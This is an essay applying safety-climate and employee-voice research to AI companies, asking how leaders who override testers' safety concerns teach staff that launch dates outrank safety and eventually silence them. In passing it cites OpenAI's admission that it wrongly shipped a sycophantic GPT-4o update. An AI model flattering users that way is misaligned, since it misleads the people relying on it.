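Companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI have told reporters that they take safety seriously. Staff hear similar statements at work, but they also see what leaders do when a safety concern threatens a launch date. Dov Zohar, an organisational psychologist at the Technion in Israel, argued that people work out a company's real priority from what leaders do in these situations. This *enacted* priority can differ from the *espoused* priority that leaders state.

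Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980. Managers at the time tended to blame accidents on careless workers, and he turned attention to management instead, according to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*. *A group-level model of safety climate* (Zohar, 2000) found that work groups within one company can have quite different climates. By 2010 he argued that researchers should measure safety climate against the demands that compete with safety, such as speed. He told Canadian HR Reporter, in *Production often takes priority over safety*, that the message workers hear in many factories is "how much they produce and how fast they produce it".

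### From one decision to a shared expectation

The process begins with a *conflict*. In the hypothetical case, the head of testing wants three more weeks, but the chief executive wants to launch on Thursday. The chief executive *decides* to launch, and the testers *observe* that the model goes out with their report unanswered. Over the following days they talk about it with colleagues, some of whom remember a similar launch last year, and settle on a *shared interpretation* that launch dates matter more than test results. Finally, they form an *expectation* about what the company will reward and support next time.

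*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) describes employees as facing many policies and procedures that often contradict one another. No single procedure shows how safety ranks against speed, so employees look for a pattern in how managers act. If managers repeatedly ignore safety problems, or deal with them only when production allows, employees come to share the view that safety has low priority, whatever the official policy.

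Employees pay most attention to situations where safety and productivity conflict, according to *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014). An example with invented numbers shows why this makes sense. Suppose a new tester thinks her company is equally likely to put safety first or speed first. Both kinds of company would tell her that safety comes first and would approve a test that takes an afternoon, so neither helps her work out which kind she has joined. But suppose a safety-first company rejects 30% of safety recommendations that would cause long delays, and a speed-first company rejects 70%. After one such rejection, she should think there is a 70% chance that her company puts speed first. After two in a row the chance is 84%, and after three it is 93%.

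If she had started 95% sure that safety came first, one rejection would only lower that to 89%. A leader with a long record of taking safety advice can therefore reject some of it without changing many minds, but the same decision may convince a recruit who has seen no others that safety doesn't come first. People don't update this neatly, and they also judge whether a particular rejection was reasonable, which the calculation leaves out.

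Zohar and Luria (2004) came closest to studying overrides. They looked at army field units whose leaders had to choose between safety and completing the mission, using how leaders usually handled such situations rather than a log of actual decisions. Units had a better safety climate when their leaders favoured safety more often, and their members agreed more about which came first when leaders were more consistent across situations.

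A launch on schedule does not by itself show that safety ranks low. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* warns against treating production pressure and safety climate as opposite measures of the same thing, because some organisations give high priority to both. If the testers had finished their thousand attempts by Wednesday and found nothing, they would have learned very little from a Thursday launch about how the chief executive ranks safety against the schedule.

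### Words and deeds

Edgar Schein, who taught management at MIT, listed six main ways in which leaders embed their assumptions in an organisation's culture:

- what they regularly pay attention to, measure and control
- how they react to critical incidents and crises
- how they allocate resources
- what they model, teach and coach
- how they hand out rewards and status
- whom they recruit, promote and dismiss

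Schein counted formal statements of values among the secondary means of shaping a culture, which reinforce it only if they match what leaders do. An AI company's safety framework is partly such a statement.

Schein's list includes much besides overrides. If the chief executive asks about the launch date every morning and about the test results once a month, his staff learn which matters more to him before any conflict arises. OpenAI's leaders were allocating resources when they refused the Superalignment team's requests for more computing power. OpenAI was reacting to a critical incident when it admitted that it had been wrong to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The admission may have repaired some of the damage among the testers who had felt that something was off, but that would depend on what happened the next time they felt that way. *Safety culture* (Bisbey and colleagues, 2019)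 similarly suggests that the development of such a culture depends on employees learning from the outcomes of their behaviour, on favourable conditions, and on consistency over time.

Tony Simons, a management researcher, called the perceived match between a leader's words and deeds *behavioural integrity*. It measures consistency, not good values. A chief executive who openly says that launch dates come first, and acts accordingly, has high behavioural integrity, though his staff will learn that safety comes second. One who promises that no model will ship without adequate tests and then cuts the tests short also teaches his staff that safety comes second, and that his promises are unreliable.

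Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, tested the idea in 54 nursing teams. Head nurses tell their staff to follow safety protocols and also to admit when they have broken one, which puts nurses in an awkward position. The researchers asked whether nurses find it easier to do both when the head nurse visibly follows the protocols. According to Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*, each team had a head nurse and at least three nurses, who put their answers in a sealed box or envelope, and the researchers looked at treatment errors six months later.

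Teams gave safety a higher priority if their head nurse's words and actions matched. These teams also had more *psychological safety*, the shared belief that people can admit mistakes without being punished. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors, presumably because they made fewer, but teams with more psychological safety reported more, presumably because they hid fewer. A ward that makes 10 errors and reports 8 would look worse by its reports than one that makes 20 and reports 5. Anyone who tried to judge an AI company by how many safety concerns its staff raise would face the same problem.

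Leroy and colleagues observed existing teams and did not change how any head nurse behaved, so a well-run ward might have produced both the nurses' carefulness and their good opinion of the head nurse. The six-month delay makes it less likely that the nurses' mood on one day explains the result.

### When only a few people see the override

Neither Zohar nor Leroy compared open overrides with quiet ones, but the mechanism suggests some differences.

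When the chief executive rejects the recommendation openly and gives his reasons, everyone starts from the same facts. Staff may disagree with him, but they can tell whether he weighed the risk or ignored it. Because anyone can write a thoughtful memo, his explanation is more convincing if it commits him to something staff can check, such as withdrawing the model if the next thousand attempts show a failure rate above the company's 2% limit.

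If the leader compresses the additional testing instead, the testers know how much they had to leave out and reasonably conclude that the company cuts corners. The product group reads only that the testing is done, so it reasonably concludes that the company is careful. Staff elsewhere may hear a rumour that "they killed the tests", though the team did run some. There is no official account to correct the rumour because no override was recorded.

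This should produce disagreement about the company's priorities, which Zohar calls a weak climate. In the 2005 study, Zohar and Luria found that where workers agreed more about top management's priorities, they also tended to agree more about their own supervisor's. The correlation was only 0.20, so agreement about top management explains little of the agreement about supervisors.

A quiet override teaches testers, whose warnings the company most needs, that it will bypass them as well as overrule them. Most other staff may never notice, whereas an open override reaches more people and could lower their opinion of the company's priorities all at once. A leader concerned only with morale this month might therefore sensibly keep an override quiet. But quiet overrides can also become public. Most of OpenAI's staff probably learned of the emailed warnings about monitoring from the New York Times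 rather than from the executives.

### How managers pass on or soften the message

Most employees rarely deal with the chief executive. Their manager turns general policies into daily instructions and has some freedom in doing so. Zohar and Luria studied this with 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 factories. Workers answered separate sets of questions about top management and their direct supervisor, such as whether top management reacts quickly when it hears of a hazard, and whether the supervisor insists on protective equipment even when it is uncomfortable. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random and recorded how much of its behaviour was safe.

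Workers' views of top management accounted for about 5% of the variation in safe behaviour between groups. Adding their views of their supervisor raised this to 19%, and views of top management then had no detectable separate effect. The researchers concluded that top management influences behaviour entirely through the supervisor. People give more weight to frequent, immediate consequences, such as a supervisor's daily praise or criticism, than to a yearly pay review. But the conclusion rests on correlations, and working safely may also lead a crew to rate its supervisor more highly.

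Where workers saw a marked difference between their supervisor's priorities and top management's, the supervisor was more committed to safety in 84.2% of groups. Zohar and Luria suggest that top managers tolerate supervisors who add safety more readily than supervisors who cut it, at least while the extra safety is cheap. However, workers gave top management a higher mean score (3.69 out of 5) than supervisors (3.37). The scores come from different questionnaires and are not strictly comparable, but supervisors may be less protective than the 84.2% implies.

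After an override, a head of testing can tell her team to keep recording every failure because she will raise the matter again, or tell them not to bother next time. At Google, Jen Gennai did some of both when she relayed both the push to release AI products and some executives' assurances about safety standards. Her staff then had to decide which to act on.

A manager who softens an impatient chief executive's message can keep a team working carefully. This can also leave the team unprepared when the chief executive overrules them on something the manager cannot hide. Zohar and Luria thought the message probably changes at every level of management as it passes down, but they studied only the top and bottom levels.

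They also found that a group's climate followed top management's priorities more closely where the work was routine and the procedures detailed. Testing a new AI model is far from routine, so managers should have more room to interpret the rules, and teams in the same company may differ widely. But AI staff often hear from the chief executive directly, at company meetings or on social media. Sam Altman announced ChatGPT's adult mode on X without warning his employees, so managers had no chance to soften the message first.

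### What the surveys and experiments found

Three meta-analyses examine how leadership or safety climate relates to safety at work. Christian and colleagues (2009) found that a work group's shared safety climate was more strongly associated with accidents and injuries than any other factor they examined. Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) combined 203 samples with more than 186,000 people and found that a supportive environment, which includes leadership and safety climate, was the job resource most consistently associated with safety across industries. Clarke (2013) compared leadership styles. Leaders who actively watch for errors and correct them seemed to matter most for getting people to follow rules, while inspiring leaders mainly encouraged people to take part in safety voluntarily. Zohar and Polachek cite the first two meta-analyses, with other studies, for the claim that safety climate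 predicts safety performance and injuries at least as well as any other known indicator, including unguarded physical hazards.

The individual correlations are moderate. In Zohar and Luria's factories, the correlation between a group's climate and its observed safe behaviour was 0.38, so climate accounted for about 14% of the variation. Zohar's 2000 study had the advantage that he measured climate before the injuries occurred. Climate in 53 groups at one manufacturer predicted the number of minor injuries that needed medical attention over the next five months.

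Experiments give better evidence about cause. For *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), researchers interviewed workers about how often their supervisors discussed safety with them, and gave the supervisors weekly feedback based on the answers. The supervisors' bosses saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety was a high priority. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that the share of conversations about safety rose from 9% to 58%. Minor injuries fell and safety climate improved in the 18 groups whose supervisors took part, while nothing changed in 18 control groups.

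The two researchers then ran similar programmes in three companies and also kept senior managers informed. At an oil refinery, the share of safety conversations in the refining section rose from about 35% to 50% during the three months of feedback. It kept rising to about 70% in the months after the feedback stopped, which the researchers took as a sign that managers had changed what they expected of supervisors. They also showed senior managers production figures to make the point that the safety conversations had not reduced output.

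Zohar and Polachek's 2014 experiment tested the theory most directly because it changed how supervisors talked about safety and speed together. The company built large metal structures and had 26 work teams. The researchers randomly chose 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to serve as controls, though one supervisor who was about to retire refused and had to be swapped. They phoned seven to nine workers per team and asked what had seemed important to the supervisor in their last conversation. The supervisors chosen for feedback saw the results as a bar chart in two private meetings of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, and set their own goals.

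| Measure (scale) | Feedback group, before and after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the last conversation (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the last conversation (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' own reports of safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
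| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

Safety climate rose about half a point more in the feedback group than in the control group, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is a lot for two short meetings. But the climate questions were about the supervisor, and the programme had just changed how the supervisor talked, so some of the gain only shows that workers noticed the change. The audits are stronger evidence because the two outside consultants who did them didn't know which teams were in which group.

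The study has some other weaknesses. The researchers planned to return a year later but had to cancel when the company changed owners, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted. They also didn't measure output, and an executive would want to know whether it changed when supervisors talked less about speed. There is an error somewhere in the phone results, because the average scores for a third topic, teamwork, started at about 0.8 on a scale that runs from 1 to 3.

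### Accidents change the climate too

A factory where someone has just lost a finger will probably score badly on a safety survey that month, and the low score may then seem to explain the accident that caused it. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis, found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. *Leading and lagging* (Payne and colleagues, 2010) looked at both directions in chemical processing, which is a closer parallel to advanced AI than a factory where people cut their hands, because the main danger is a rare, large accident.

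Injury records are also unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that as many as two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. If people hide more injuries where the climate is bad, the worst workplaces will look safer than they are, and the true link between climate and injuries could be stronger than the published one.

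For *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, Cooper and Phillips (2004) surveyed a manufacturer's employees twice, a year apart, and tracked their behaviour. Changes in climate scores did not necessarily match changes in behaviour, and Cooper and Phillips concluded that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents was less clear-cut than people assume. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys taken at one time. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) could list only eight studies that had tried to change safety climate, most of them by working on how supervisors deal with their staff.

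The reverse effect would make a survey at OpenAI in late 2026 hard to interpret. A low score could reflect the executives' response to the two employees' emails, the attack on Hugging Face, or weeks of bad press.

### From factory workers to AI researchers

The general mechanism probably applies to AI staff, who also hear many stated priorities and have to guess which one their leaders will act on. The nursing teams show that it is not confined to manual work. Middle managers also play a role outside manual work. In Maltese intensive-care units, clear and suitable safety procedures were associated with the number of clinical incidents partly through what managers did, according to *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units*. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue from past accidents that the conditions behind earlier disasters,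 such as permanent rush and a culture of "no bad news", are common across the technology industry, but they did not survey the staff of AI companies.

Overrides could affect safety culture less in AI companies than in factories. A factory worker who skips a safety rule risks injuring herself, while a tester who lets a weak safeguard through mostly puts strangers at risk. The tester may have joined the company because she cares about those strangers, so an override might change her opinion of her employer but not how carefully she works. A production worker also usually has to take the supervisor's word about a chemical's toxicity, but a head of testing has the expertise and data to check the chief executive's reasoning, and she might find most overrides sensible.

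Other differences could make it stronger. Factory workers learn from frequent small accidents whether their rules are adequate. An AI safeguard can be too weak for a long time without anyone noticing, and Zohar warned that a company can go years without an incident and still have poor safety practices. With so little feedback, AI staff may rely even more on how their leaders behave. They also see few big decisions. A team with three major launches a year cannot observe much of a pattern, so each decision may influence staff more than it would on a factory floor, where a supervisor chooses between speed and safety several times a day.

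The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of overrides themselves. In Zohar's experiments, safety climate improved after supervisors were persuaded to give safety more weight. The experiments didn't test how far climate would fall if a supervisor rejected a safety recommendation, and no responsible company would allow such a test. The damage from one rejection could be larger than the benefit from one good conversation, or it could fade in a month. Whether an honest explanation limits the damage is also untested. These questions matter because, as *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* argues, people who sense a good safety climate are more willing to talk openly about safety.

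An AI company could learn some of this without staging anything. Each month, it could ask every team the same few questions about what their leaders would do if a test result threatened a launch, then compare the answers from before and after real decisions. The samples would be small, and in a team of eight, a tester whom the chief executive has just overruled may not believe that the survey is anonymous.

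## How an overruled concern affects the next decision to speak

A few months after the Thursday launch, the head of testing gets another doubtful result when the next model's safeguards fail in 3 of 50 attempts. She can recommend a delay, mention the figure in passing, or leave it in her notes. Researchers who study this choice usually attribute silence to *fear* of what will happen to the person who speaks, or to *futility*, the belief that raising a concern will change nothing. An override can strengthen either, and a promise not to punish anyone does little to encourage a tester who expects the launch to go ahead anyway.

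### Fear and futility

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) examined why so many people in the same organisation keep quiet about problems they all know about. They argued that staff come to keep quiet collectively, by comparing notes on how managers behave. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of their work, describes the result as a shared perception that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both.

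Employees often conclude on thin evidence that speaking up is dangerous or futile. Someone disagrees with a decision and then misses an expected promotion, and colleagues who hear about it infer that the company punishes critics. Managers ignore a few comments on one policy, and staff decide that managers ignore all comments. Morrison and Milliken thought that employees can therefore overestimate both the danger and the futility. Top managers may not realise that they are missing anything and may take the silence for agreement. A chief executive who hears no objection to his fifth launch could believe that the testers now agree with him.

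Fear is the better studied of the two reasons, usually through psychological safety. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts in a chain of casual restaurants, then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. The surveys asked whether people agreed with statements such as "It is safe for me to speak up around here". Staff spoke up more when they saw their manager as open to ideas, largely because they felt safer. In the ten-month study, openness still predicted speaking up after accounting for how much each person had spoken up before, but an inspiring leadership style did not. As with the espoused priorities in Zohar's work, an open-door policy could not replace a manager visibly welcoming what people said.

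The effects were small, with leaders' behaviour explaining an extra 6% of the variation in voice in the first study and 2% in the second. Detert and Burris suggested that data from restaurants may underestimate the effect, because a cook who is unhappy with her boss can move to another restaurant nearby. Experienced AI testers may be about as mobile as cooks, so the estimate may not be too low for them. The link was stronger among shift managers whose bosses rated them as good performers. A leader who stops listening might therefore lose more input from the people whose opinions are most valuable, though one restaurant chain is limited evidence.

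*How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* looks specifically at safety concerns, using 249 questionnaires from three Chinese companies, mostly in manufacturing and construction. Employees who thought management gave safety a high priority were more likely to say they raised safety concerns, with a correlation of 0.52. Accounting for psychological safety weakened this link by only about a fifth, so most of it must have another explanation. Futility is an obvious candidate, since people who think management cares about safety should also expect it to act on their concerns. But the survey didn't measure futility, and because it collected all its answers at one time, it can't rule out that speaking up improves the safety climate.

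It is hard to say whether fear or a sense of futility matters more. NYU Stern's *Research in the News* describes interviews that Milliken and two colleagues held with 40 employees at knowledge companies. Most had kept quiet about some concern, and their third most common reason was that speaking up would make no difference. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, published by a society of work psychologists, cites some later evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. People may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that nobody listens than to admit they were afraid.

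### When speaking up is worth the trouble

The two reasons fit into a simple rule. An employee speaks up if

*p* × *B* > *c*

where *p* is the chance she sees of leaders heeding her, *B* the benefit if they do, and *c* the personal cost of speaking. (The *p* in the earlier inequality about delay was something else, the chance that the safeguards are inadequate.) Futility means a low *p*, and fear means a high *c*.

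As an invented example, let *B* be 10 and *c* be 4, in the same arbitrary units, so that the head of testing speaks as long as *p* is above 0.4. Suppose she starts out as hopeful as someone who had seen leaders heed three safety recommendations and override one. Her *p* is then 3/4, or 0.75. Statisticians would write this belief as Beta(3,1). Each override she sees adds one to the total but nothing to the number heeded, so *p* falls to 3/5, then 3/6, and so on.

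| What she has seen | *p* | *p* × *B* | Speaks if *c* = 4? | Speaks if *c* = 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.75 | 7.5 | Yes | Yes |
| One override | 0.60 | 6.0 | Yes | No |
| Two overrides | 0.50 | 5.0 | Yes | No |
| Three overrides | 0.43 | 4.3 | Yes | No |
| Four overrides | 0.375 | 3.75 | No | No |
| Four overrides, then one case of support | 0.44 | 4.4 | Yes | No |

She stops speaking up after the fourth override. If she has also seen the company retaliate against someone who spoke up, and this raises *c* to 6, she stops after the first override, because it lowers *p* × *B* to 6, which no longer exceeds *c*.

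Once she stops making recommendations, leaders have none of hers to accept or reject, so *p* stays at 0.375. If the company then appoints a new chief executive who would accept 80% of all safety recommendations, she has no way of finding out. Morrison and Milliken thought that real organisations get stuck in a similar way. They warned that it is extremely hard to restore people's faith in a system they distrust, and that employees may respond cynically even when managers sincerely ask for their views.

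She can still learn from colleagues who keep raising concerns. If the chief executive delays a launch on another tester's advice, her *p* rises to 4/9, or about 0.44, and she will report her next doubtful result. But if he then overrides her, *p* drops to exactly 0.40 and she goes quiet again, having raised only one more concern.

Colleagues stop speaking up at different times. Five testers might share her belief and her view of the benefit, but face personal downsides of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 from speaking up. They would fall silent after 1, 2, 4, 6 and 11 overrides respectively. After the sixth override, only one would still speak, and executives could easily dismiss her warnings as one person's obsession. Once she stopped too, nobody would be left to find out if the leaders had changed.

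A long record of taking safety advice also lets leaders override more concerns before staff stop raising them. If the head of testing had started with 30 recommendations heeded and 10 overridden, her *p* would also have been 0.75, but it would have taken 35 overrides in a row to stop her from speaking up.

The rule makes her too short-sighted, because it ignores what she could learn by speaking. At a *p* of 0.375, speaking has an average benefit of 3.75 and a downside of 4, so her expected loss is only 0.25. In return, she might learn that the leaders do listen. If she expects at least two more occasions like this one, the chance of learning that outweighs the loss, and she should speak once more as an experiment. A tester who is about to leave the company, or who thinks this is her last launch, has less reason to experiment.

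Real people don't carry such numbers around, and often they don't weigh anything up at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and later surveys to study beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They identified five:

- The boss will take criticism of a plan personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
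- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up is bad for your career.

People partly acquire these beliefs early in life and may keep quiet because of them even where speaking up is safe. A new tester could therefore stay silent before she has seen any override, so the chief executive isn't to blame for every unspoken concern. The belief about solid data is a problem for AI testing because testers may have only limited evidence before a launch, such as three failures in 50 attempts.

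### What people do after a refusal

For her thesis at Michigan State University, *Voice Resilience*, Danielle King (2015) ran an experiment on how people respond after a boss rejects their ideas. Students imagined that they worked for a marketing company and suggested improvements to a supervisor's campaign. Three to five days later, the supervisor turned their suggestions down. The supervisor was either polite and sympathetic or blunt, gave either detailed or vague reasons, and blamed either the quality of the ideas or a lack of resources. Another group learned that the company would not use their ideas but heard nothing from the supervisor, and another was offered a bonus instead of an explanation. Everyone then had a chance to comment on new material.

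A considerate refusal made students feel safer about speaking up, especially those with less resilient temperaments. Detailed reasons had no detectable effect on whether students thought speaking up was useful. Students who got no reply saw less point in speaking up than those who got a good explanation, but no less than those who got a poor one. Whether the supervisor blamed the idea or the budget made no clear difference.

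Students in the online role-play who thought speaking up was useful made more suggestions the second time, while those who only felt safe did not. This is the study's most direct evidence on futility and fear, but the students had no job to lose, so fear had little chance to affect them.

The experiment has other weaknesses. King's main results were not statistically significant without her controls for traits such as self-esteem. Students rated even the detailed explanations at only 2.37 out of 5 for specificity, against 1.87 for the vague ones, so she hardly tested the effect of a specific answer. She also had to exclude 139 of her original 532 participants because they had made no suggestions. They had less faith than the others that speaking would help, so the results leave out the people who were already least inclined to speak. King returned to the subject with Ann Marie Ryan and Linn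 Van Dyne in a 2019 article, which SIOP cites for the point that conditions after a first attempt influence whether people speak again.

There is far more data on strangers who send ideas to companies. *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2019) covers 70,159 organisations that invited ideas from the public and received them from about 1.3 million people. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say “No Thanks”*, 88% of people got no response to their first idea. Those who received a rejection, even one without an explanation, were more willing to send another idea than those who heard nothing. An explanation increased their willingness further, particularly if its style resembled the contributor's own. How closely the reply engaged with the idea made no difference.

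The organisations chose whom to answer, so the people who got replies may have differed from the rest. They also had no career at stake and were sending in ideas for free, which suggests they already liked the organisation. An employee whose boss has overruled her four times may not take a fifth refusal as a sign of interest.

Both studies suggest that the courtesy of an answer matters more than its content, but that may not hold for a head of testing, and neither study included people in that position. She knows the subject better than the chief executive does and would want to know whether he disputes the failure rate, the likely harm or the consequences of waiting. A warm message that ignored her data might annoy her more than a curt one that addressed it.

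The findings on unanswered ideas do fit quiet overrides rather well. If the chief executive grants the tester three weeks of extra testing but no computing power, she never gets a refusal that she could argue with or learn from. King discusses research by de Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) on *pseudo voice*, in which a manager invites opinions without meaning to consider them. Employees seem most likely to suspect this when nobody tells them how their input was used, and they then speak up less. In the example, a tester who believes that she received a fair hearing might count each override as half, so that it would take seven to silence her instead of four. Explaining the decisions would still only delay her silence if the leader kept rejecting everything she raised.

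A suggestion for a marketing campaign also differs from a warning about a model. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of what follows when employees speak, separates *promotive* voice, which proposes improvements, from *prohibitive* voice, which points out present or future harm. A recommendation to delay a launch is prohibitive. Prohibitive voice can be riskier for the speaker because it puts listeners on the defensive and they may miss the good intention behind it. The evidence from King's students and the crowdsourcing contributors mostly concerns promotive voice, so it may understate how much a refusal discourages warnings.

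Nieberle and Fladerer also note that when a manager rejects an employee's suggestion, the employee may lose standing with the co-workers who see it happen. An override can therefore raise *c* as well as lower *p*, even if no executive intends to punish her. This effect could be weak, or her standing could even rise, if the testers see her as a brave colleague who lost an argument. But if the product group thinks she nearly stopped their launch, she will find it harder to get their help next time.

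Overruling a concern can affect more than whether staff speak up again. In *Voice is not enough*, Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues observe that frontline health-care staff whose ideas go unheard are more likely to burn out and less likely to take part in later efforts at change. After several overrides, an AI company could still have a full team of testers but get much less from them.

### Crews who spoke up before an accident

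Accidents also happen when people do speak up. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents*, studied cockpit voice recordings from 172 aviation accidents between 1962 and 2018. They marked each safety concern raised in transcripts with 14,128 turns of conversation, and found at least one in all but two of the accidents. They then examined the three turns after each concern to see how others responded, for example by rejecting the concern or ignoring it. These responses, which they called *safety listening*, varied much more than whether anyone spoke.

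Unlike surveys and role-plays, the recordings capture what crews said while they were in real danger. But the sample is unavoidably biased. According to *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data*, which describes how the team built the collection, the transcripts came from public accident investigations, so flights on which a captain listened to a concern and landed safely are missing. The study therefore can't show how often listening prevents an accident, although it does show that speaking up is often not enough.

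AI testers may stop speaking up if leaders overrule them often enough, even where a co-pilot would continue. A co-pilot who sees the ground approaching could save his own life by speaking. If *B* is 1,000 instead of 10 and *c* is still 4, he should speak as long as he sees more than a 0.4% chance that the captain will respond. An AI tester rarely faces such immediate danger, and she has months between launches to decide that speaking is pointless, while a crew in trouble may have minutes.

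The cockpit study is more useful as a warning to companies that measure themselves by counting concerns. Such a company could have excellent figures and still be heading for an accident if nobody acts on the concerns. Researchers have largely neglected how people respond to concerns. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, a later study of how flight crews respond to one another, cites a review that found only 57 studies of safety listening, and notes that researchers often assume a concern will be dealt with properly once someone has raised it.

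### Fewer concerns, or better ones

An executive might welcome hearing fewer concerns, on the grounds that testers who know he rejects weak recommendations will check their results more carefully and bring him only strong ones, which saves everyone time. This is partly right. In the example, a head of testing with a *p* of 0.75 will speak about anything whose benefit is above 5.3, while at 0.375 she will speak only if the benefit is above 10.7. The overrides have made her drop the concerns she considers minor and keep the ones she considers serious.

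But she has to judge how serious a concern is before anyone has investigated it. OpenAI's expert testers thought only that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 felt slightly off, and people stop making remarks like that when they expect to need a strong case. Her *p* also probably varies between concerns. After several rejected delays, she will expect leaders to refuse another delay, but she may still expect them to approve an easy fix. She will then keep raising concerns that have easy fixes and stop recommending delays, regardless of which matters more. The company may receive as many concerns as before.

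Suppose a company's models contain 12 real problems each year, and employees raise half as many concerns in the year after a prominent override. These figures are invented. Employees may have become better at judging which concerns to raise, or they may be keeping quiet about real problems. Neither the number of concerns nor the share that turn out to be right is enough to distinguish between these explanations.

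| | Year before the override | Year after, if judgement improved | Year after, if staff went quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Concerns that proved right | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Share of concerns that proved right | 25% | 50% | 35% |
| Share of the 12 real problems that someone raised | 83% | 83% | 58% |

Accuracy rises in both versions, because people who have gone quiet still report the cases they are sure of. An executive who saw only the first three rows might think things were going well in either case. The last row distinguishes the two explanations, but the company can fill it in only by finding out about problems that nobody raised.

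Some unreported problems come to light when users, outside researchers or an incident expose them. The company can then ask its staff, with protection for those who answer, whether anyone had noticed the problem earlier and why they had not reported it. If several people had noticed, the number of reports was low because people stayed silent. If nobody had, the testers may need better tools. A company can also plant known faults in a test model, without telling the testers, and see how many of them reach the person who decides on the launch. This count doesn't show whether the testers missed the other faults or noticed them and didn't report them, so it helps to check their working notes as well. If a fault appears in the notes but not in the report, somebody chose to leave it out.

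Notes can also reveal concerns that people raised only in part. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) call this *muted* safety voice in *The sounds of safety silence*. The head of testing might report three failures in 50 attempts but leave out her view that the company should wait. Any database would count her report as a concern, but the chief executive would not learn that she opposed going ahead.

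Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) argue in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* that the effect of speaking up on a unit's performance depends on whom people speak to. If testers stop telling the chief executive about their worries and tell each other instead, official reports will fall even though the testers are still worried. A drop in signed reports while anonymous ones hold steady or rise would suggest that staff fear punishment. Anonymity protects people from punishment but doesn't make anyone listen, so if both kinds of report fall while staff still admit to worries in confidential interviews, they more likely believe that speaking up is futile.

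The company should also record how leaders respond. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) presents a way of coding how people react to safety concerns in real conversations. The London School of Economics suggests that organisations could use it to compare listening before and after a change. The researchers developed the tool with aviation in mind, and an AI company would need recordings or good minutes of its meetings to use it. If the number of concerns fell mainly in teams whose leaders had dismissed earlier ones, and held steady where leaders had engaged with them, it would be hard to attribute the whole decline to better judgement.

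Even with all of this, a comparison within one company would be uncertain. The two versions in the table differ by three problems out of 12, which could easily be chance, and real companies don't know the true number of problems in their models. The comparison would become more reliable over several years and several overrides, or if companies pooled their figures. Until then, an executive can't be sure that a year with few reported concerns means his testers have improved.

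## How pay, promotion and departures reinforce a leader's choice

A leader's decision can keep affecting a company after the leader comes to regret it, because pay and promotion keep rewarding the people it favoured while others leave. Suppose the chief executive regrets the Thursday launch and decides, a year later, that he will grant the next request for three extra weeks. By then the company has held its annual reviews. The product manager who met the launch date is now a director, the head of testing got an average rating, and two of her most careful testers work elsewhere, so the next request may never come.

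### Hoping for candour, rewarding the launch

Organisations often reward the behaviour they want to discourage. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a well-known 1975 article, gives examples. Managers hope for quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects". They hope to hear bad news early but reward people for agreeing with the boss.

One of his examples is an insurance company that wanted staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained about underpayments but rarely about overpayments, so new staff soon learned the saying "When in doubt, pay it out!" Outstanding workers got a 5% raise instead of the usual 4%, but anyone absent or late three times within six months lost the whole raise. The raises therefore encouraged attendance more than accuracy, though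 no manager had said that accuracy didn't matter.

Kerr blames such results partly on managers, who like simple, objective measures and tend to reward whatever is easy to see. Managers can see whether a model launched on time, but not the attacks that a tester prevented. Some mistakes are also easier to see than others. The doctors Kerr describes would rather treat a healthy person than miss a disease, because a missed disease can bring a lawsuit. An AI company that has never had a serious accident probably pushes its testers towards missing real problems instead, because everyone knows who held up a launch over a false alarm, while a weak safeguard that a tester let through may never be discovered.

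Kerr also suspects that some managers are getting exactly the behavior they want, despite what they say they hope for. Staff can't easily tell an insincere leader from one who hasn't noticed what his promotions reward, and in both cases they learn from the promotions which behavior gets people ahead.

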